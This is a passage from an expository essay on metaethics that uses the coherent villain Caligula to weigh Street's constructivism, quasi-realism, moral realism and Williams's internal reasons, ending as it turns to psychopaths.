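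Blackburn answers that this question has no force if answering it requires setting aside everything one values. He is practically certain that happiness is better than misery. Evolution probably made him think so, and in that case it led him towards a truth. He can imagine coming to value misery more, but he regards this as a terrible deterioration. In his view, we can judge whether evolution has served us well only by examining particular values, such as sympathy and fairness, with the help of other values. Similarly, we cannot check our beliefs about the physical world without relying on some of them.

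Street accepts the comparison with the physical world only up to a point. We also use our beliefs about logs to explain why evolution made us good at noticing logs, but that explanation requires the logs to be there, because people who fail to notice them trip and hurt themselves. The explanation of why people value survival works just as well if survival has no value. Blackburn replies that she is looking in the wrong place for support, which comes from judging each value on its merits.

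This reply entitles the guard to stay confident, but Caligula can make it too. He is practically certain that misery is better than happiness, and he can credit his upbringing with teaching him this. The quasi-realist will say that the difference between them is that misery is *not* better. That is a moral judgment, which on her view is the right kind of answer. But it relies on the guard's certainties, so it gives no independent reason to prefer them to Caligula's.

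Blackburn also claims that Street's argument would defeat her own theory. She allows that people can be wrong about their reasons, so she must accept that some things would be wrong even if people thought otherwise. But for Street, these truths depend on the rest of what a person values. Evolution cannot have steered someone's values as a whole away from truths that those same values determine. Street avoids the problem because she accepts Dependence, which the quasi-realist rejects.

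Gibbard makes a larger concession in his reply to Street. He grants that we would know no normative truths if they had to meet the standards for scientific facts, which require an explanation of how we came to detect them. He denies that they have to meet these standards, because he thinks a normative judgment is a matter of planning. This fits his theory well, but it also shows that the guard's "fact" that Caligula has a reason to stop is rather unlike the facts realists had in mind.

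Quasi-realists may not capture what people mean by independence. They read "Cruelty would be wrong whatever anyone thought" as one more moral claim. *Why Quasi-Realism cannot Accommodate Moral Mind-Independence* (2022) objects that most people take it to be a claim *about* morality, and that quasi-realists cannot plausibly explain why so many would misunderstand their own words. Rivals of quasi-realism may also be able to use its strategy. Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, argues that reductive realists can copy it when critics accuse them of making conflicting judgments both true. A Humean constructivist might try to do the same by saying, as an expression of her own attitudes, that Caligula has a reason to stop, whatever he values. But this conflicts with her theory that his values determine his reasons, so she would have to give up either the theory or the claim.

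### Deliberating with other people

Schwartz and Velasco report that James Lenman pressed Street to say what state of mind a normative judgment expresses. Street had agreed with expressivists that this state differs from ordinary belief. Lenman concluded that it must be a state of valuing, and that constructivists are therefore expressivists of a kind. Schwartz and Velasco avoid this conclusion by treating "ought" as a report, but the guard found that this "ought" does not express what she means.

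Lenman's own theory combines expressivism with a constructivist account of how a community settles moral questions. It holds that moral judgments express attitudes, but that people who live together cannot all simply act on their own attitudes. They have to deliberate and look for rules they can justify to each other. Suppose villagers are deciding when they may burn rubbish, and they weigh the convenience of a fire against the smoke. If one villager adds that he enjoys hearing his neighbours cough, the others need not count this in favour of more fires. Hare's later theory would have counted his pleasure as one more preference, but the villagers can refuse to count it on the moral ground that nobody should have to put up with smoke for the sake of someone else's malice.

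The villagers can reject torture for fun in the same way. Nobody could justify it to the victims, and the villagers do not have to find an inconsistency in Caligula's values first. Since moral judgments help decide what counts in the deliberation, the procedure cannot explain where all moral reasons come from. That would be a serious failing in Korsgaard's project, but it matters less to Lenman, who can explain those judgments as expressions of attitudes the villagers already have.

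A nation of self-serving Caligulas could also deliberate together. They might agree to leave one another alone and torture only foreigners, and each could justify this rule to all the others. Lenman does not have to accept that the rule is right even for them, because he can object that they have left the foreigners out. The Caligulas would fully understand this objection, since they designed the rule to leave the foreigners out.

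## The coherent villain as an argument for moral realism

Realists think that when the guard tells Caligula he has a reason to stop, she is stating an independent fact. The coherent villain gives them an argument for this view.

1. Caligula is possible.
2. Caligula has a reason not to torture.
3. So some reasons do not depend on the values of the people who have them.

The conclusion contradicts Dependence but does not by itself establish realism, because Gibbard can accept the conclusion too. A realist must add that independent facts explain it better than plans do.

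Some philosophers rest the case for realism mostly on the intuition about torture. *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a series of blog posts on Street's dispute with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, reports that Dworkin prefers realism even if realists cannot explain how we know moral truths. In his view, only realism supports the conviction that torture is wrong always and everywhere. Other realists have tried to supplement this conviction.

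### From the failure of constructivism to realism

The American philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau poses a dilemma for constructivists in *Moral Realism* (2003). If they build moral standards into the standpoint that determines what is right, as Rawls did, they leave those standards unexplained. If they leave moral standards out, nothing guarantees that the results will resemble morality, as Caligula illustrates.

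Shafer-Landau also defends the second premise. He argues that we rightly blame people so bent on cruelty that none of their motives would restrain them, and that we could not rightly blame them for acts they had no reason to avoid. Someone who agrees with Foot can answer that blame requires only that the act be wrong.

William FitzPatrick, another American realist, argued in 2005 that Korsgaard's derivation of morality from the value of our own humanity does not work and that her objections to realism fail. Humeans agree with him about the derivation but conclude that Caligula has no reason to stop. To get from Korsgaard's failure to realism, FitzPatrick also needs the premise that Caligula does have a reason to stop.

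In *Taking morality seriously*, Enoch (2013) gives two arguments that do not start from Caligula's reasons. The first is that theories which reduce morality to preferences have unacceptable moral consequences. If two friends want to spend the afternoon differently, neither should insist on her own preference, and they might toss a coin. If the guard's opposition to torture were just another preference, perhaps she should toss a coin with Caligula to decide whether the prisoner is tortured, but obviously she should not. Street can reply that the guard values compromise about afternoons but not about torture, so her own values give her reason to stand firm. Even if Enoch is right, his argument concerns what the guard should do and leaves open whether Caligula has a reason to stop.

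Enoch's second argument is that we cannot deliberate without normative truths. A student choosing between law and medicine tries to discover which choice makes more sense, and so assumes there is something to discover. In *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, Worsnip argues against Enoch's comparison between believing in normative truths because we need them to deliberate and believing in entities because we need them to explain the world. A constructivist can also accept that deliberation requires truths, but say they are about what follows from one's values. Enoch would object that the student is thinking about law and medicine, not about herself. But Caligula thinks about his prisoners when he deliberates, and this does not show that his reasons are independent of his values.

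### Agony and future Tuesdays

The English philosopher Derek Parfit defended realism with cases in which the agent harms only himself. If you know that you will be in agony next year unless you act now, and you do not care, Parfit thinks you still have a reason to act. Philosophers who derive all reasons from what a person cares about at the time have to disagree. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, counts Street among them. Shemmer's own example is a young hiker who jumps between rocks above a cliff without a rope and, for now, does not care that he might end up in a wheelchair, cursing his younger self.

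David Sobel, who thinks reasons come from desires, tries to explain the intuition without realism. People in agony by definition want it to end, so if you face agony next year, you will then have a reason to avoid it. Sobel adds a principle of rationality that if you will have a reason to get something, you now have a reason to help your later self get it. Shemmer objects that a scholar may know he will one day lose his intellectual interests and live only for money. On Sobel's principle, the scholar must start working now towards a fortune he doesn't want. Sobel says following the principle serves a person's concerns, but this assumes that future concerns already count, which is what he needs to prove. Shemmer thinks future reasons matter now only in some cases.

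Even if Sobel's principle handles the hiker's case, it doesn't give Caligula a reason to care about his prisoner's agony. It transfers reasons from one part of a person's life to another, and Caligula will never feel that agony. To give him such a reason, the principle would have to transfer reasons between people, as Korsgaard's claim that reasons are public was supposed to do.

Parfit describes a stranger case, a man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, and his preferences may be perfectly consistent, but most people think he is making a mistake.

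Street thinks this conviction weakens once we imagine such a man in detail. Her version of him, Indy, becomes detached from pain on Tuesdays, and he seems peculiar but not mistaken. According to *Objectivity and Truth*, she thinks Caligula's reasons would probably also seem less counterintuitive if we could imagine him fully and vividly.

Richard Chappell objects in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* that Indy's pain may not be as bad on Tuesdays. In a dungeon without a calendar, Indy could even work out that it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him. To find out whether Indy cares about the day itself, Chappell offers him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday, both produced by a machine. On Tuesday the machine will make him believe it is Wednesday, so that he cannot detach himself from the pain. If Indy chooses Wednesday,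 he is sane but cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

A fair test of Caligula must likewise hold his victims' pain fixed while we learn more about him. We might learn that his species evolved to love the sound of screaming, or that he finds in cruelty what other people find in music. These facts would make him easier to understand, but they would not count in favour of torture, just as the details of the finance minister's marriage would not count in favour of her sugar tax.

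Street can still say that the details correct a mistake. People who hear a one-line description of Caligula may assume that part of him recoils from what he does, because part of them would. If so, they are attributing to him a reason he would have only if he were more like them. Richard Chappell's reply shows that Indy is the wrong case for testing our intuitions, but it does not rule out this explanation of our reaction to Caligula.

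### Does Caligula himself have the reason?

The second premise says that Caligula himself has a reason to stop torturing people. Someone who rejects the Humean verdict may instead be thinking that torture is wrong, or that we have reason to stop him. When a shark attacks a swimmer, the attack is terrible and the lifeguard has reason to drive the shark away, but the shark has no reason to spare the swimmer. Unlike a shark, Caligula can deliberate and so can have reasons, but it doesn't follow that he has a reason to stop.

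According to a reader's comment on *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home*, a blog post about Street's work, Street asks people to put aside their intuitions about moral language when they judge Caligula's reasons. This would let her separate wrongness from reasons, as Foot did. Manne (2011) independently supports this separation in *Not by Reasons Alone*, arguing that practical reason is not the master concept of ethics and that desires have irreducible significance for what people should do.

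As the reader points out, the separation creates another problem for Street. If Caligula's acts are wrong whatever anyone values, there are independent moral truths, and she meant her evolutionary argument to count against those as well. So she has to say that the wrongness of his acts also depends on somebody's attitudes. Many people who think his acts are wrong would reject this, even if they were unsure what reasons he has.

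Realists could also use a weaker second premise, that Caligula lacks conclusive reason to torture. Dependence implies that he has conclusive reason, since everything he values supports torture. So if the weaker premise is true, Dependence is false, whether or not he has a reason to stop. The weaker premise is easier to believe, but we are also more likely to believe it for a bad reason. Telling someone that he has conclusive reason to do something usually encourages him to do it, so we may hesitate to say this about Caligula only because we don't want him to torture people.

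Parfit's cases avoid some of this confusion. The man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays hurts nobody else, so when we judge that he is making a mistake, we are probably not just condemning him morally. But even if his case shows that Dependence is false, Caligula might still have no reason to spare the prisoner. Someone could hold that everyone has a reason to avoid his own agony, whatever he cares about, and deny that everyone has a reason to prevent other people's.

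### A villain who grants the fact

Suppose the realist convinces Caligula that, as an independent fact, he has a reason to stop. Caligula might accept this and still ask why it should matter to him. This is Korsgaard's normative question again, and she thinks realists refuse to answer it. They say moral claims bind us because they are true, but Caligula is asking what authority these truths have over him.

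In *Normativity*, Parfit discusses a story of Hare's. A young Swiss guest read a book by Camus and concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare persuaded him that to say something matters is to express concern about it, and since the guest was concerned about several things, he ate a hearty breakfast the next morning. Parfit thinks Hare missed another use of "matters", in which suffering matters whether or not anyone is concerned about it. Caligula has the opposite problem to the guest. He cares passionately about something, and the realist tells him that something else matters too.

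Hare asked his readers to imagine one world with objective values and another in which those values had been annihilated, while people went on caring about the same things. He could see no difference between them. Parfit answers that nobody can coherently imagine both worlds. If suffering is bad, it is necessarily bad, just as five and three necessarily make eight, so there is no possible world where the same suffering is not bad. If suffering could not have the property of being bad, it is bad in no possible world. This argument defends the claim that realism makes sense, but it does not explain why Caligula should care.

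Parfit's answer to Caligula would rely on a distinction between two questions. "What should I do?" is normative, and it might have a true answer that an adviser could give. "What shall I do?" asks for a decision, which nobody can make for someone else through advice or philosophy. If Caligula wants to know whether he *should* give weight to his victims' pain, he has just granted the fact that settles the question, but he still has to decide whether he *shall*.

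This reply is good if Caligula wants a further reason to act on his reasons, since he could repeat that demand after any answer. It is less satisfying if authority is supposed to have some hold on the person under it. *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016), a volume of responses to Parfit, describes his view that nothing matters unless there are objective normative truths. Caligula might answer that suffering mattered to him before he heard of such truths and that learning of them has not changed this.

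### Knowing what one ought to do

In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) makes a related point that doesn't depend on anyone's indifference. He accepts that there are mind-independent facts about what people ought to do and that we know many of them, but he denies that knowing them settles what to do.

His argument uses a second property, which he calls the *twin* of ought. Suppose someone ought to kill one person to save five, but ought-twin not to. Two communities, one guided by ought and the other by ought-twin, could know all the facts about both properties and still disagree about whether to kill. Someone who knew both standards, like the traveller who knows the Caligulas' language as well as ours, would still have to decide which to follow. The realist will tell her, correctly, that she ought to follow the first, but she also ought-twin to follow the second.

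Caligula can use this argument. Suppose that "ought-twin" applies to whatever action causes the most suffering. Caligula then knows that he ought to free the prisoner and that he ought-twin to torture him, and he tortures him. If the realist calls him irrational, Caligula can agree and add that he is perfectly rational by the standard of ought-twin.

A realist might answer that "ought" marks a more natural division in the world than its twin, as "gold" does compared with "gold or found on a Tuesday". Clarke-Doane borrows a reply from the philosopher Matti Eklund, who imagines two communities with different tastes in food. One community's word for "tasty" happens to match the presence of a certain chemical element, and so picks out a more natural property than the other's. Nobody would conclude that this community has better taste. If "natural" is itself a normative word, it has a twin too,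 and the same problem arises again.

The realist could deny that twin properties exist. Eklund compares the view that they do exist to the view that the mathematical universe is as densely populated as it can be. But according to Clarke-Doane, even if only one such property existed, people would still have to decide whether to consult it. *Against SCHMOUGHT* argues instead that the commitments people take on in possessing and using some normative concepts rationally rule out rival concepts that play the same role. If so, Caligula could define "ought-twin", but he could not coherently use it to guide his life as other people use "ought". His plans are already formally consistent, though, so he would probably ask whether "coherently" means more than that here.

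The realist's most direct answer is that concluding that one ought to do something *is* settling what to do. Clarke-Doane replies by asking what "settling" means. If it describes a factual relation, there is a twin relation as well. If it expresses a commitment, then we settle what to do by making that commitment rather than by knowing a fact, as expressivists have always said.

Parfit could accept much of this, because he agrees that people still have to decide what to do, whatever the facts are. But he would deny that anything is missing, since he thinks Caligula ought to stop and is mistaken if he believes otherwise. Other realists, such as Enoch, give normative facts a larger role and say that they are for deliberating and deciding what to do. Clarke-Doane's argument suggests that normative facts are not enough for this on their own.

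Clarke-Doane's argument applies to constructivists too, because it assumes only that statements about what people ought to do are factual. On Street's theory, a woman can learn the fact that her values as a whole favour leaving her job, and she still has to decide whether to leave. The argument therefore does not support Humean constructivism over realism, although it may support Gibbard's view over both.

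### How anyone could know

Realists also have to explain how people could know facts independent of everything they value. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, used her evolutionary argument against realists before she extended it to quasi-realists. She argued that realists must either deny or assert that natural selection's influence on people's values is related to the independent truth.

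If realists deny any relation between evolutionary forces and moral truths, Street says, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our values matched those truths. She compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Reflection cannot guide people to the truths, she argues, because the same forces shaped the values they rely on when they reflect.

If realists assert a relation between evolution and the truth about reasons, Street thinks they have to say that evolution favoured people who could detect that truth, as it favoured fast cheetahs. She considers this bad science. In her view, people who thought they should return favours did well because returning favours brought them help. In evolutionary terms, such a judgment works like the mechanism that closes a Venus flytrap on an insect, linking a circumstance to a useful response without having to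 detect a truth about value. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) defends the explanation that Street rejects, and *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* questions whether her evolutionary hypothesis is plausible.

Realists who use Caligula in their argument have to say that his values are coherent but false and that theirs are roughly true. Street compares them to a woman who insists that she has won the lottery when she knows only that she bought a ticket. The comparison assumes that every coherent system of values is about equally likely to be the true one. Lottery tickets have equal chances because the draw is random, but no random process determines which values are true. A realist can therefore consistently think that pain is far more likely to be bad than good, though Caligula can just as consistently think the reverse.

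The most promising reply to the dilemma is a third-factor account, which *Applications in Metaethics* traces to Robert Nozick. Helping one's children escape from predators spreads one's genes because it keeps the children alive, and it is right for the same reason. Evolution could then have led people towards a moral truth without anyone detecting that truth, because the fact that helping keeps children alive explains both why the judgment that one should help them spread and why it is true.

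Street objects that this assumes the moral truths in question. It is like counting six chairs in a room and concluding that one's eyesight must be reliable because there are six chairs. She thinks we can give a better defense of eyesight, since we can explain why evolution made us good at noticing things like logs. *Applications in Metaethics* doubts that this defense is better. Suppose we find a history book of unknown origin and read, halfway through, that inspectors checked all such books and destroyed the unreliable ones. This gives us no reason to trust the book. The evolutionary explanation of eyesight similarly relies on what people have learned by looking, so the problem is not special to morality.

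Evolution may not be essential to the problem either. *Applications in Metaethics* notes that Street wants her argument to persuade even an alien investigator who might have come into existence five minutes ago. Berker (2014) concludes in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?* that we can learn very little from evolution about what ultimately grounds normative facts.

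Street's own theory also has trouble explaining how people know about one another's reasons. The guard's values determine her own reasons but not Caligula's. To know his reasons, she has to find out what he values and then apply Dependence. According to *Applications in Metaethics*, Dependence itself rests partly on normative intuitions. Street would then have to explain why those intuitions are reliable, as she asks the realist to do.

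Realists can therefore fairly refuse to prove their values reliable from scratch, though they then have no argument that would persuade Caligula. Their refusal also leaves Street's case against them inconclusive. *Applications in Metaethics* points out that she still has to show that her evolutionary argument outweighs the implausibility of the claim that Caligula has conclusive reason to torture. An investigator who was more certain that Caligula has no such reason than of any other normative claim could follow her argument to the end and consistently remain a realist.

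## Internal reasons and what can be said to an unmoved wrongdoer

Bernard Williams's view also implies that someone like Caligula may have no reason to stop, but it does not rely on Street's constructivism or her evolutionary argument. Williams started from the idea that a reason must be something a person could act on, and he asked what other people can honestly say to a wrongdoer who does not care.

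### What a person can reach by deliberating

In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), Williams distinguishes two interpretations of the claim that someone has a reason to act. The claim is true on the internal interpretation only if the action would serve one of his motives, while on the external interpretation it can be true whatever his motives are. Williams argues that external claims are false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else.

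Bernard Williams holds that each person has a "subjective motivational set", which includes desires, loyalties, projects, habits of evaluation and patterns of emotional reaction. None of these has to be selfish.

Desires based on false beliefs do not give people reasons. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. If he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, his desire and belief explain what he did, but Williams says he had no reason to drink it.

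Sound deliberation corrects such mistakes, but it also includes fitting several aims into one day, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more, and working out what would make for an entertaining evening. It can also use imagination to remove or create desires. Someone who longs to retire early may lose the desire once she pictures the empty afternoons, and picturing something else may give her a new one. On Williams's later formula, which *The Predicament of Temporality* (Bagnoli 2025) calls his settled position, a person has a reason to do something only if a sound deliberative route leads to it from his motivational set. Williams deliberately left the limits of such routes vague because he thought there was no fixed boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion.

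This makes his view more hopeful about ordinary wrongdoers than it may sound. If a patient denies any interest in his health and we tell him he has a reason to take his medicine, we may be assuming that at some level he wants to be well. We can similarly guess that a cruel man still has some shame or affection. We cannot make such a guess about Caligula, because he has only one aim and already imagines his victims' pain vividly, which makes him keener to cause it.

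Williams's formula states only a necessary condition for having a reason. It implies that Caligula has no reason to stop, but not that he has a reason to torture anyone. Williams thought the condition was probably sufficient too, but he did not argue for this at length. Someone who accepts only the necessary condition can therefore reject Street's conclusion that Caligula has conclusive reason to torture people.

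### Why a reason must be able to explain an action

Williams's example of an external claim comes from Henry James's story about Owen Wingrave, whose family urges him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. His relatives would insist that he has a reason to enlist even if they knew that nothing in him could lead him to it. Williams argues against such claims.

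1. If something is a reason for acting, someone could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain what he did.
2. The truth of the family's claim could not by itself explain why Owen enlisted, because they think it is true even while he has no motive to enlist.
3. If Owen came to *believe* the claim, that might explain why he enlisted. But a man who believes that family honour is a reason to enlist already has a motive for enlisting, so an internal claim is now true of him.
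4. To find out what the external claim means, we therefore have to ask how Owen could come to believe it. A rousing speech might persuade him, but a defender of external reasons wants him to believe it because he has considered the matter correctly. The claim then implies that if Owen deliberated rationally, he would come to want to enlist, whatever he had wanted before.
5. But Owen has no motive from which to reach this conclusion. If he could get there by sound deliberation from the motives he has, he would have had an internal reason all along.

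Robertson, in *Reasons and Practical Possibility*, notes that Kantians and other externalists often accept Williams's first step, that people have a reason only if they can act for it. Others offer counterexamples, such as Mark Schroeder's case of Nate, which Brunero discusses in *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*. Nate loves successful surprise parties and hates unsuccessful ones. The fact that friends are waiting in the living room to surprise him seems to be a reason for him to go in, but he cannot act for it, because learning about the party would spoil the surprise. Defenders of Williams can say that it would be good for Nate to go in, although he has no reason to. Brunero answers that Nate *ought* to go in, as any informed adviser would agree, and that what someone ought to do depends on his reasons.

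Nate's case weakens the argument from explanation but does little to show that Caligula has a reason to stop. Nate's reason depends on something he loves, and the only obstacle to his acting on that reason is that learning of it would destroy it. Caligula, by contrast, knows all about his prisoners' pain and is still unmoved.

### The unmoved husband

In a later paper on blame, Williams describes a man who treats his wife badly. Someone tells him that he has a reason to be nicer to her, because she is his wife, and he answers that he really does not care. Further conversation shows that nothing in his motivational set would lead him to change. Williams thinks we can still call him ungrateful, selfish, sexist or brutal, and say that it would be better if he treated her well. We can also help her leave him or use the law to restrain him. But Williams thinks it would be false to say that he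 has a reason to be nicer. In his earlier paper, Williams calls the suggestion that such a person is irrational "bluff".

T. M. Scanlon objected in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that the criticisms Williams allows imply the one he rules out. To call the husband inconsiderate is to say that he gives too little weight to his wife's feelings, which is a deficiency only if he ought to give them more. Ignoring the number of letters in her name would not be a deficiency, because that number is not a reason for anything. So her feelings seem to be a reason for him, and his deficiency is that he doesn't see it.

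Williams replied in 2001 that the husband cannot escape criticism by pointing out that he lacks the relevant motives. He may well have a fault, but for Williams the fault is that his wife's feelings are not among his reasons. Someone without a sense of humour also lacks something worth having, but it does not follow that he has a reason to go to comedy clubs. Scanlon could answer that "inconsiderate" is an accusation, whereas "humourless" usually is not. But this may be because the husband's deficiency hurts his wife. Other people then have a reason to want him to change, even if he has no reason to change.

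Scanlon can call the husband unreasonable without calling him irrational. Williams accepted that his opponents could say this, so they can avoid the charge of bluffing. They still have to explain why his wife's feelings give a reason to someone who could never come to care about them.

Scanlon also reads internalism as a rule about what we should count as a reason. On this reading, when we are asked what the husband should do, we have to disregard his wife's misery because he does not care about it. Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, argues that Williams's later work supports a different reading, on which internalism describes from outside how people come to have reasons. A kind husband thinks about his wife's illness, not his own motives, even if her illness would not be a reason for him without those motives. Queloz compares the motives to a person's eyes, which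 she needs in order to see but which are not part of what she sees.

We can understand the reasons of people with different motives by taking up what Williams called the ethnographic stance, which means thinking as they do without adopting their values. Caligula's guard can do this, find no way to reason from his values to mercy, and still treat the prisoner's pain as a reason for mercy in her own decisions. On Queloz's reading, internalism does not require her to give up this view. But she also wants to say that the pain gives *Caligula* a reason to stop. Williams can call this claim false only if the truth of any claim about a person's reasons depends on that person's own motives. Scanlon and the expressivists deny that it does.

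### Could reason or conversion change him?

Williams's conclusion about the husband depends on what reason can do. In *Skepticism about practical reason*, Korsgaard (1986) distinguishes doubts about whether reason alone can determine what people should do from doubts about whether it can motivate them. She argues that the second kind always depends on the first. She agrees that reasons must be able to motivate people, but only insofar as they are rational. A man who is terrified of needles may want to live and know that he needs an injection to survive, yet feel no inclination to have one. He still has a reason to have it, but his fear is making him irrational. If reason also required people to respect one another, the husband's indifference might likewise be irrational.

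Williams can accept this conditional claim. He treated Kant's theory as a limiting case of internalism, on which sound deliberation can lead to morality from every possible set of motives. Bagnoli thinks that requiring deliberation to be sound brings Williams closer to the Kantians. So Korsgaard's paper shows that a Kantian can accept internalism and still believe that everyone has moral reasons. But the Kantian has to say which principle of reason would take Caligula from his love of suffering to mercy, and Korsgaard's later attempts to find one fail in his case.

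John McDowell rejects step 4 of Williams's argument. In *Might there be external reasons?* (1995), he argues that a person can come to consider a matter correctly without deliberating from existing motives. A man who hears a string quartet as noise might spend years among musicians and come to hear what is good in it. He didn't reason his way there from his earlier tastes, but he may now be hearing something that was there all along. Similarly, the husband might undergo a conversion after which his wife's unhappiness strikes him as a reason, and McDowell can say that it was already a reason before the husband noticed.

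But people can convert to cruelty too. A kind man who joined Caligula's court and learned to enjoy the screams might say that he now recognised what was good about them. McDowell would say that only a virtuous person sees this correctly. As Brunero points out, the argument then depends entirely on defending this richer idea of good deliberation. Caligula will ask why kind people's perception should be the standard, and to answer him McDowell needs something like the realist's claim that cruelty really is bad.

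Williams also complained that external reasons are not about the particular person who is supposed to have them. A husband with a violent temper has a reason to leave the room when a quarrel starts that a perfectly patient man does not have. McDowell can allow for this, because a virtuous adviser would take the temper into account. But the husband probably has this reason on Williams's view too, if he wants to avoid prison.

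### From internalism to Kant

In *Moral Reason* (2014), the philosopher Julia Markovits combines internalism with the Kantian conclusion that everyone has moral reasons. Sobel (2016), in *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, sets out her argument roughly as follows.

1. What a person values after procedurally rational deliberation gives him reasons. Deliberation of this kind avoids faults such as inconsistency, but does not assume that any particular end is worth having.
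2. He has to explain why his values have this power. It would be arbitrary to treat his reason to eat pomegranates and his reason to play Parcheesi as two unrelated facts.
3. He cannot adequately explain it by saying that what he values gives reasons only to him.
4. The best explanation is that his ends matter because he matters. Other people matter in the same way, so their ends give him reasons too.

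Caligula can easily give a unified account of his ends because he has only one. Markovits considers a similar person, who cares only about collecting stamps. She objects that the collector lacks humility, since he dismisses nearly everyone else's sense of what is valuable and cannot say why his own is better.

Sobel finds this argument persuasive against someone who thinks that his own values give everyone reasons and that other people's values give nobody any. But the self-serving Caligula can repeat his answer to Korsgaard, that his values give reasons only to him and his victims' values give reasons only to them. Sobel finds no argument that this position is incoherent. On this crucial point, Markovits says only that she suspects one person's reasons must reflect a value that everyone can recognise.

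The impartial Caligula is easier to accuse of dogmatism, because he thinks everyone has reason to increase suffering, whatever they value. But his benevolent twin is dogmatic in the same way, so a lack of humility cannot be what makes Caligula worse. Markovits describes a physicist who sacrifices his own well-being to pursue knowledge, and the twin would give no weight to that pursuit unless it relieved somebody's pain.

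Kyla Ebels-Duggan, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, doubts that we should presume everyone's ends matter equally. She thinks this presumption is so close to morality that "any moral skeptic worth his salt" would resist it. She also questions whether humility favours internalism. Markovits accepts that hardly anyone disputes that torturing people for fun is wrong, so it is not obviously arrogant to be confident of this before finding a procedural mistake in Caligula's thinking.

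Brunero criticises another of Markovits's arguments for internalism, which compares reasons for action with reasons for belief. Markovits thinks that, apart from sensory experience, what people have reason to believe depends on what they already believe. Brunero imagines a doctor who prescribes a drug without looking at the patient's chart, which records a severe allergy to it. Nothing the doctor already believes suggests that the drug is dangerous, but the chart was available, and she should have known. If available evidence can be a reason for someone who has ignored it, the comparison gives little support to the claim that the husband's reasons depend on what he already cares about.

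### When there is no point in saying it

Kate Manne also defends internalism, but she considers it a sad truth and does not claim that everyone has moral reasons. She argued in 2014 that something is a reason for a person only if his ideal adviser would be apt to mention it while reasoning with him. This adviser is well informed, well disposed towards him, and the person most likely to get through to him. Manne uses P. F. Strawson's distinction between engaging with someone as a person and treating him as a problem to manage or work around. If an adviser talks to the husband about his wife knowing that nothing she says on the subject will ever move him, she is no longer reasoning with him. On Manne's view, he therefore has no reason to change.

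The natural objection is that a claim can be true even when there is no point in making it. Manne would reject this distinction for claims about reasons, because she thinks the idea of a reason comes from the practice of reasoning with people. So Brunero looks for objections that do not assume the distinction. He describes someone so brainwashed that no adviser could get her to accept the evidence. The evidence still gives her a reason to change her beliefs, and being brainwashed is bad partly because it makes her insensitive to such reasons.

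Brunero also points out that people reason *about* one another. Two friends may list the pros and cons of a third friend, Bernie, going to a certain university without asking which of these considerations would impress Bernie. Caligula's guards could likewise list the prisoner's agony among the reasons against what Caligula plans to do. Manne could reply that the guards' list shows only what would be best. That reply is less plausible for Bernie's friends, who want to know what *he* should do. But much of what they list probably concerns things Bernie cares about, so the example does not establish that Caligula has reasons unconnected with anything he cares about.

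### Blaming someone who does not care

Williams thought that when we blame someone, we usually imply that he had a reason to act differently. If so, blaming the husband seems to be a mistake. But Williams suggested that blame can also work *proleptically*, by helping to bring about what it presupposes. As Queloz explains, drawing on work by Miranda Fricker, a claim about someone's reasons may be false when it is made but become true because of its effect on that person. Suppose the husband does not care about his wife but wants a friend's respect. The friend's anger may show him what is expected of him and lead him to take his wife's feelings seriously. He would then have the reason his friend said he had.

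In *Properly Proleptic Blame*, Bagley (2017) finds a puzzle in angry blame that demands that the wrongdoer recognise what he has done. If sound deliberation would lead him to recognise it, he has made a mistake in deliberating, and hostility seems unnecessary. If it would not, the demand seems futile. Bagley answers that there is often no fact about which conclusion a person would reach by deliberating soundly. His values may allow several conclusions, and people who blame him are pressing him to reach one of them.

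Bagley's main example comes from E. M. Forster's novel *Howards End*. Margaret has forgiven her husband, Henry Wilcox, for having had a mistress. Her sister Helen has had a lover, and Henry refuses to let the two sisters spend Helen's last night in England together at his house. Margaret seizes his hands and demands that he see the connection between Helen's affair and his own. Henry accuses her of blackmail. She lets go of him, stops being angry and decides to leave. On Bagley's reading, she was angry while she cared whether Henry would recognise what he had done, and she withdrew when she stopped caring.

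Withdrawal is also the more fitting response to Caligula. He has no wish for anyone's respect and no other motive that could lead him to regret what he does. The self-serving Caligula might want his guards to think well of him because his safety depends on it, but their anger would influence him only as a threat. People can still condemn him and lock him up. The real emperor may have been different, because his love for his sister and his desire for worshippers could have led him to regret what he did. Bagley allows that we can sensibly blame the dead in this way, though they can no longer respond.

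*Indifference as excuse* (2023) argues that the more wrongdoers act from indifference, the less interpersonal blame they deserve. Many philosophers hold the opposite view, and Brunero's medical examples seem to support it. A careful doctor who could not have known about a patient's rare allergy is not to blame for prescribing the wrong drug, but a doctor who knew and did not care is. The two views may concern different kinds of blame. We can condemn the uncaring doctor severely and still doubt there is any point in demanding that she appreciate what she did.

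This difference weakens Shafer-Landau's argument for realism, which relies on the claim that we could not rightly blame people bent on cruelty if they had no reason to stop. If blaming Caligula means condemning what he does, Williams can condemn it without saying that Caligula has a reason to stop. If it means demanding recognition from him, the demand is futile even if realists are right about his reasons. Bagley similarly argues that external reasons in general would not solve the puzzle about blame even if they existed, because a wrongdoer with no deliberative route to them still could not appreciate them.

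## Experiments on moral judgment in psychopaths

The unmoved husband and Caligula are imaginary, but clinicians have described real people who seem to resemble them. *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* recounts that in the early nineteenth century the French psychiatrist Philippe Pinel wrote of "insanity without delirium" in patients who showed no remorse or restraint. Clinicians now call such people psychopaths. Philosophers have used them to ask whether someone can reason well and understand morality but still not care about it.

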